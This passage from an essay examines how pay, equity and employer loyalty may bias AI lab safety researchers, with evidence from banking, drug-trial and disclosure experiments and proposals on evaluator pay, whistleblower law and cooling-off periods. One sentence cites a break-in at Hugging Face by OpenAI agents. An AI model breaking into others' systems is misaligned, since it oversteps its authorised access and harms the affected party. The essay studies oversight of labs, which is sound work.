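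We know least about the employees who told outsiders that the company had made a binding commitment. Some may have misunderstood the policy, and others may object to the new one. A third group may have sincerely valued the old commitment and now sincerely think it was a mistake, which would mean their standards had changed. Messages the employees wrote in 2023 and 2024 would help to identify this group. Anyone who joined after February 2026 never worked under the old commitment, so they could accept its absence without changing their mind.

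### A delay the policy may not have required

Anthropic soon showed that it could still slow down. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called reducing the risks from its models a top priority. On November 30, news outlets reported a delay that chief executive Dario Amodei had announced in an essay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company had put off pre-training its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes a delay in training, while CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delayed release. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he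 was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

So critics were wrong to take the new policy to mean that Anthropic would never slow down alone. But six weeks is much less than the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required, and we don't know whether the company would accept a delay that let a competitor overtake it.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on news of the delay. Employees with equity may therefore have less reason to oppose a short delay than critics assume, though investors could react very differently to a long one.

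### Bankers reminded of their profession

An experiment on bankers gives one reason to think that a job can change what people accept. For *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal randomly divided 128 employees of a large international bank into two groups. One group answered questions about their work, such as which bank employed them. The other answered questions about everyday matters, such as how much television they watched.

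Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew beforehand whether heads or tails would win, and each winning toss could earn them $20. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but an honest group should report winning about half of its tosses.

The group that had answered questions about television and similar topics reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is close enough to 50% to be chance. The group that had been thinking about their jobs reported winning 58.2%. If all the wins above 50% were lies, that group misreported about one in six of its losing tosses. Similar reminders had no such effect on people who worked in other industries.

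This experiment tests what people are willing to do, so it bears more directly on acceptable practice than most of the research on beliefs. Because employees of the same bank were randomly assigned to the two groups, the difference between the groups can't be explained by banks hiring dishonest people. The result suggests that people can hold one standard at home and another at work, and that a few questions can change which one they apply.

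In *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (2019), Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo later ran the coin-tossing task with more than 700 bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding these bankers of their profession did not make them significantly more dishonest. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with an honest culture may be more willing to let researchers in. Norms may also differ between countries or banks, or the original result may have been partly due to chance, since it came from a fairly small sample at one bank.

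If norms differ between banks, they could differ between labs too, so a study of OpenAI might not apply to Anthropic. Researchers could adapt the experiment by asking lab staff how much risk a company may accept before releasing a model, after reminding a random half of them of their employer. A gap between the two halves would mean that employees apply a different standard when reminded of their employer. If there were no gap, the job might have had no effect, or it might have changed their standards so thoroughly that they apply the new ones without a reminder. Lying about a coin toss is also plainly wrong, whereas many thoughtful people disagree about how much risk a lab may take.

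### Sponsored studies of drugs

Medicine has far more data on how an employer or sponsor affects published research. Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues reviewed it in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They combined 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies paid for by manufacturers with studies that had other funding.

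Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of 100 sponsored ones would.

Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The difference may instead come from how companies choose which products to test, what to compare them with and which results to publish. Some of it may be innocent, because a company has good reason to pay for large trials of the drugs most likely to work.

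The review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate for other studies. This comparison is less certain because it is based on fewer papers, but it is more relevant to judgement. It suggests that sponsors also influence how researchers interpret results, and a researcher's view of acceptable risk would affect that interpretation.

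Safety researchers at labs are in a similar position when they write about their employer's models. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic presents test results and then judges whether the benefits justify the risks. Williams and Freund compare this to grading one's own homework, since outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. Researchers could run a study like the Cochrane review by asking experts whether a report's conclusions follow from its results, without telling them who wrote it. The study would need reports from several labs and from evaluators such as METR, and it still wouldn't show whether the writers believed their conclusions.

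### What lab safety teams publish

Researchers' sense of good practice also affects which problems they study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure and colleagues, compares research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six American universities. It examines 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, selected from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025.

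Strauss and colleagues found that the companies increasingly focused on the period before a model's release, especially on alignment and testing, and paid less and less attention to problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias. They also found large gaps in research on misinformation, addictive features, copyright, and the use of AI in medicine and finance.

The simplest incentive-based explanation is that companies avoid topics that could embarrass them or lead to lawsuits. A study showing that a chatbot is addictive could help someone sue its maker, while a study showing that a future model might deceive its developers makes the company look responsible. Even if no manager forbids a topic, researchers may learn which projects get approval and computing power, and come to regard those as the important ones.

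Access to unreleased models could explain why companies do so much alignment research, but access can't explain why they publish so little about problems that appear after release, because companies also have the best data on how people use their products.

Comparative advantage, in which each group does what it does best relative to the others, is a better alternative explanation. A university can study bias in a public model quite cheaply but can't easily study a model during training, so a lab researcher who cares equally about both problems might sensibly leave bias to academics. Selection matters too, since many people joined labs because they were already worried about misaligned AI. In 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller and had only just begun to sell Claude, it named alignment and evaluating dangerous behaviour as its main interests.

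Published papers also give an incomplete picture of what the labs study, because a company may keep a lot of research on misuse and addiction private for legal or security reasons. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by approach. They found little on some subjects, including the safety of many AI systems interacting, but they couldn't see what the companies had left unpublished.

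Following individual researchers would help separate these explanations. If people who studied bias at a university drop the subject soon after joining a lab, selection can't be the main explanation, though the lab may have hired them for something else. Asking them which problems they now consider most important, and which they would work on if they were completely free to choose, would show whether their opinions had changed too. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers access to data on how people use their models. If academics then published much more on addiction and misinformation, we would know that lack of access had been holding them back. We still wouldn't know why the companies, which already had the data, had published so little.

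## Measures meant to protect researchers' judgement

Before accepting a lab job, researchers who fear it will distort their judgement can write down their views, as Carlsmith did, along with what would make them leave. This is the easiest way to guard against drifting towards colleagues' views.

Vague conditions for leaving a lab are easy to reinterpret. "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" may never apply at a company where everyone believes they take safety seriously. A researcher who joined Anthropic in late 2023 and wrote "I will leave if it drops its commitment to pause" would have faced a clear decision in February 2026. They might have had good reasons to stay, but would have had to explain them to anyone who had a copy of the note.

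Nobody has tested whether such notes work at labs. But the students in the mock lawsuit became much less biased when they listed the weaknesses in their own case, so a useful note would probably include the best arguments against taking the job.

Researchers can also keep their spending low, as Carlsmith planned to, so that they can afford to resign. Someone with $500,000 in savings can live without a job for five years on $100,000 a year, but for only 20 months on $300,000 a year. Low spending makes it easier to leave, but it doesn't reduce what the researcher gains by staying.

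### Giving away the extra pay

Jay Bailey tried to remove that gain in advance. While applying for several jobs, including one at a frontier lab, Bailey promised to donate whatever a lab safety job paid above a less lucrative alternative. If the lab paid $900,000 a year and the alternative $200,000, for example, Bailey would donate $700,000 a year and have the same amount to live on either way.

Bailey had thought the promise was an unnecessary precaution, but it made the lab job much less appealing almost at once, even though there was no offer yet. Bailey hadn't noticed the pull of the money before, and could detect it only by comparing how the job felt with and without the promise.

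This is one person's introspection. It suggests that money can affect how attractive a job looks to someone who thinks they don't care about money, but it doesn't show that money changed what Bailey believed about AI risk. The promise is hard to enforce, though Bailey told several close friends or relatives about it and invited people to ask whether it was being kept, even in front of others. Another drawback is that it removes the usual reason to look for better pay, and Bailey wouldn't recommend it for most careers.

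A pledge to donate shares removes the personal gain but can leave the donor with a stake in the company. For example, a researcher might hold shares worth $830,000 and have promised them all to a malaria charity. If she recommends delaying a model and the share price falls by 10%, she is no poorer, but the charity loses $83,000. If she believes the charity saves lives, she may find that harder to accept than losing the money herself.

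A researcher with equity in a lab can reduce her financial stake in it by selling the shares as soon as they vest and donating the cash. She would still have a stake through the shares that haven't vested. To avoid the stake completely, she would have to turn down the equity.

### Paying evaluators in cash

Labs could remove the equity stake by paying only cash to the people who judge whether a model is safe. Job advertisements in 2024 suggested that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all gave their safety staff equity. People argued online that year both for and against changing this.

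The main objection to paying evaluators in cash rather than equity is that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it stands to lose money. If an evaluator with $5 million in shares calls a model too dangerous to release, colleagues can see that they mean it. Evaluators with equity may also seem more like ordinary members of the company, so others may be more willing to accept an expensive decision from them. Supporters of cash replied that if a company cares how loyal an evaluator seems or how much money they lose by giving a warning, its risk management is already broken.

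Equity may make warnings more credible, but it may also make them rarer. Suppose ten evaluators have serious doubts about a model. If they hold equity, four might speak up, each with an 80% chance of persuading the company. If they are paid in cash instead, seven might speak up, each with a 50% chance. With these invented numbers, cash leads to slightly more successful warnings on average (3.5 rather than 3.2), but a small change would reverse the result. Which is better depends on whether the bigger problem at labs is that too few people give warnings or that the company ignores the warnings it gets. The person who raised the objection thought cash was better, given how labs actually work.

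Cost is a weaker objection. Based on the 2024 estimate of pay for mid-level researchers, replacing equity with cash would cost about $570,000 a year per person, or about $28 million for 50 evaluators. A company that has just raised tens of billions of dollars can easily afford that.

Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Executives make the final decision about a release, and they often own the most shares. Having to give up future equity would also discourage researchers from moving to the evaluation team. If the share price tripled, evaluators would earn far less than colleagues whose packages had started at the same value, and the best evaluators might ask to transfer.

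Participants in the debate suggested other ways to pay evaluators. One was to pay them nothing until events proved them right, then award them a huge prize. But only people with other income could afford to do the job, and a warning that leads a lab to fix a model may never be proved right. Another was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. This would reward the right outcome, but someone would have to decide when AI had met those conditions, perhaps decades later.

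Earlier vesting is a smaller change. If a four-year grant of 10,000 shares vested monthly from the start, with no one-year cliff, a researcher who resigned in month ten would keep about 2,083 shares, worth about $173,000 at $83 each. She would have less reason to keep quiet about her doubts during the first year. She would still own shares, though, so earlier vesting needs to come with a chance to sell them. It would also make it easier for employees to leave, which is the main reason companies delay vesting.

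### Protecting people who speak up

Some measures protect researchers' freedom to speak more than their judgement. Protecting speech also helps protect judgement, because people have less reason to avoid reaching an alarming conclusion if they can report it safely.

A lab can promise not to punish researchers for criticizing it, as OpenAI once threatened to do in its exit agreements, and let them publish their disagreements with its official risk assessments. Outsiders could then challenge the researchers' reasoning, which would help against filtered information and groupthink. Some results would reveal trade secrets or help people misuse a model, so the lab will want to review papers first. It could agree to a deadline for that review and limit it to security risks and confidential data, so that managers couldn't block a paper for being embarrassing.

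SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to give certain employees an internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks anonymously. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the company must give monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to its board, so board members can't easily claim they hadn't heard about a problem.

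SB 53 also bans retaliation against employees who take certain concerns to the authorities. Any employee can report a developer for breaking the law, including by misleading the public about catastrophic risk or failing to follow its own published safety framework. If a company promises less in its framework, its employees therefore have fewer breaches to report.

If no one has broken the law, the protection is much narrower. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety. The danger must come from a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators.

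The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with more than $500 million in revenue. The employee can also sue for damages, which could cost the company far more. Someone at the attorney general's office also has to understand an employee's report. The office has said it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*.

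No single federal law covers whistleblowers at private companies, and the existing protections mostly apply only to specific kinds of wrongdoing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned the government.

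Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill much of this gap. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if it breaks no law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections, extended to contractors. As of August, both were still proposals. Congress may not act soon, since Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

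Even a good whistleblower law leaves researchers with a financial stake in the company. It may let them recover pay lost through retaliation, but it won't compensate them if their warning makes their shares fall.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

The usual remedy for a financial stake is to disclose it. Readers can then allow for possible bias, and the person making the judgement may be more careful. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found in an experiment that disclosure can make advice worse.

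The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some saw jars of coins for about ten seconds from a metre away and guessed their value, earning more for accurate guesses. Others acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely and suggested a value to a guesser. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when it was too high. Half of the guessers whose advisers had this conflict saw a note about how their adviser was paid.

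Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages. The jars were really worth $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers' private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisers' suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guessers' estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Guessers' earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

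Disclosure made advisers exaggerate more. Guessers seemed to discount the advice a little more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their individual guesses were more scattered and further from the truth, so they earned less, even though their average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right.

Cain acknowledges that students in the experiment tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. He and his colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of local houses, which participants could judge better. Conflicted advisers suggested an average of $236,137 when the conflict was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that the people they advised again earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

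Loewenstein and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it. They may also feel entitled to mislead someone who has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. In a follow-up, participants judged biased advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

In the coin experiment, advisers' private estimates hardly changed, so most of their exaggeration was deliberate. A lab researcher's bias is more likely to be unintentional. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. When the bias is unintentional, readers don't know how much to correct for it. If a researcher puts the risk of a release at 5% and discloses $2 million in shares,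 a regulator can't tell whether to adjust the estimate to 6% or 20%.

Disclosure can also make people less willing to reject advice. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, participants chose between two dice games, one clearly worse than the other. When an adviser with a conflict of interest recommended the worse game, 52% of participants chose it if the adviser kept the conflict secret, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. Participants who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less, but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. They were far less likely to follow bad advice when someone else had told them about the conflict in secret. A lab's board may feel the same awkwardness with a colleague, so it would be better for someone other than the evaluators to give the board a list of their shareholdings.

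Disclosure works much better when people can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose between a payment scheme that rewarded accurate guesses and one that rewarded guesses that were far too high. Of those who didn't have to disclose their choice, 63% took the second scheme, compared with 33% of those who had to. In a later experiment with university alumni, the shares were 39% and 16%.

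A lab could apply this by letting evaluators choose between cash and shares and publishing each one's choice. But the advisers gave up the chance of a few extra dollars, while an evaluator might have to give up millions. The effect may also depend on professional standards. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure usually made real financial and medical advisers less biased, because it reminded them to put clients first. AI evaluation is a much younger profession with less settled standards.

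### Recusal and cooling-off periods

A person with a conflict of interest can also step aside from the decision, which is called recusal. This works well when only a few people have a stake. At a lab where nearly everyone owns shares, recusal would leave almost nobody to decide, so the lab would need outsiders or evaluators without equity.

Outside evaluators could recuse themselves from judging a former employer, but that would leave the work to people who know the lab less well. Recusing themselves for only a few months might not be enough, since the bias that researchers found among SEC staff hired from industry took several years to fade.

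Cooling-off periods bar officials from certain jobs for a year or two after they leave government, to discourage them from doing favours for future employers, as the patent examiners did. By December 2025, 40 American states had such restrictions. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared state legislators before and after the laws took effect with those in states that had no such law at the time. The laws cut the share of former legislators who became lobbyists within a year from 6.1% to about 2.2%.

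They also reduced the number of new candidates by about 15%, with a larger drop among moderates and independents. Fisman and colleagues explain that losing a future lobbying career matters less to people with strong ideological motives, who run for office anyway. A strict rule at an AI institute could similarly deter people who are open to working at a lab later, leaving the institute with a larger share of the labs' firmest critics. Its staff might then be less tempted to do labs favours but more biased against them.

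Evidence that these laws improve decisions is limited. In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, Law and Long (2012) studied the state commissioners who regulate electricity prices. If the commissioners had been doing favours for power companies, prices should have fallen after states restricted their later jobs. Industrial prices fell relative to their previous trend for a few years, but household and commercial prices didn't. More encouragingly, Fisman and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that local government bonds became simpler after states restricted the later jobs of the officials who issue them. This suggests that the banks selling the bonds had lost some influence.

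The laws may also reduce expertise in government. Law and Long (2011) found in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise and served shorter terms. But Fisman and colleagues found no clear effect on legislators' education, and they cite an Italian study in which restrictions led to better-educated politicians. The effect probably depends on who wants the jobs that the laws restrict.

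A one-year ban on joining a lab would cost an AI evaluator at the top of the US federal pay scale about $1.1 million, if the job they had to wait for paid Anthropic's average. But if they expected to work there for five years, they would still have four years of high pay ahead. The ban could therefore put off many good applicants for evaluator jobs while leaving most of the incentive to please the lab.

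### Better-paid independent posts

Funders can reduce the pay gap by raising salaries outside the labs. Researchers who already prefer independent work would find it easier to turn down a lab job, and those with doubts about their lab would have somewhere else to work.

LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, is the largest recent attempt. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, enough to employ about 130 people for five years at an assumed cost of $300,000 each per year, or about 31 people at Anthropic's average pay. Computing costs would reduce either number considerably. Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more and answers to no shareholders.

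Public money frees researchers from shareholders but makes them depend on governments, which may want a successful national AI industry or lose interest after an election. Committing the funding many years in advance would reduce that dependence. Public money would not give researchers access to unreleased models, so some safety work would still have to happen at labs or with their cooperation.

### A researcher who could delay a release

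One way to compare these measures is to follow a researcher who must decide whether to recommend a long delay to a new model. Her financial reason not to recommend it is roughly

*fall in the value of her shares + rise in the chance of losing her job × cost of losing it + fall in the chance of a better job × value of that job*

First, suppose the lab pays her $900,000 a year, partly in equity, and she owns $2 million in vested shares that she can't yet sell. She thinks a delay would lower the share price by 5%, costing her $100,000. She also thinks recommending it would raise her chance of losing her job by five percentage points. She would otherwise stay for two more years, and her next best job pays $200,000, so losing this one would cost her $1.4 million. The expected cost of the added risk is 5% of that, or $70,000.

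If the lab pays her $900,000 entirely in cash and she owns no shares, the $100,000 disappears but the $70,000 remains. A high salary gives her a reason to keep her managers happy even when it doesn't depend on the share price.

Now suppose that she works for an outside body that the lab pays to test its models. She earns $300,000 and has no shares. If she recommends a delay, the lab has a 20% chance of hiring a different evaluator next time. She would then lose her job and six months' pay, so her expected loss is $30,000. She also hopes to join the lab for two years at $900,000 a year, which would pay her $1.2 million more than her current job over that time. If her recommendation lowers her chance of an offer by five percentage points, her expected loss rises by another $60,000.

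| Arrangement | Shares | Present job | Future lab job | Total reason not to recommend a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary and equity | $100,000 | $70,000 | None | $170,000 |
| Cash only | None | $70,000 | None | $70,000 |
| Outside body that the lab pays | None | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |

With these invented numbers, the outside evaluator is under slightly more financial pressure than the lab employee on a cash salary. Some of the amounts could change sign, because Anthropic's shares rose on news of its six-week delay and a lab may prefer to hire tough evaluators.

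Contract terms matter as much as the form of pay. The lab could give its cash-paid evaluator a fixed term that managers can't cut short, which would remove most of the $70,000. If a government collected fees from the labs and chose the evaluators itself, the outside researcher would no longer risk losing the lab's business. She would still have a reason to please a future employer, which a cooling-off period would only partly remove.

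None of these arrangements deals with pride or loyalty to colleagues. In Engel and Glöckner's study, people playing interns became biased just from arguing for one side, so the lab could have one person write the case for release and another judge it. The judge would still have to persuade people with a lot of money at stake. A 5% fall from the offer price would cost Anthropic's staff about $11.6 billion in total.
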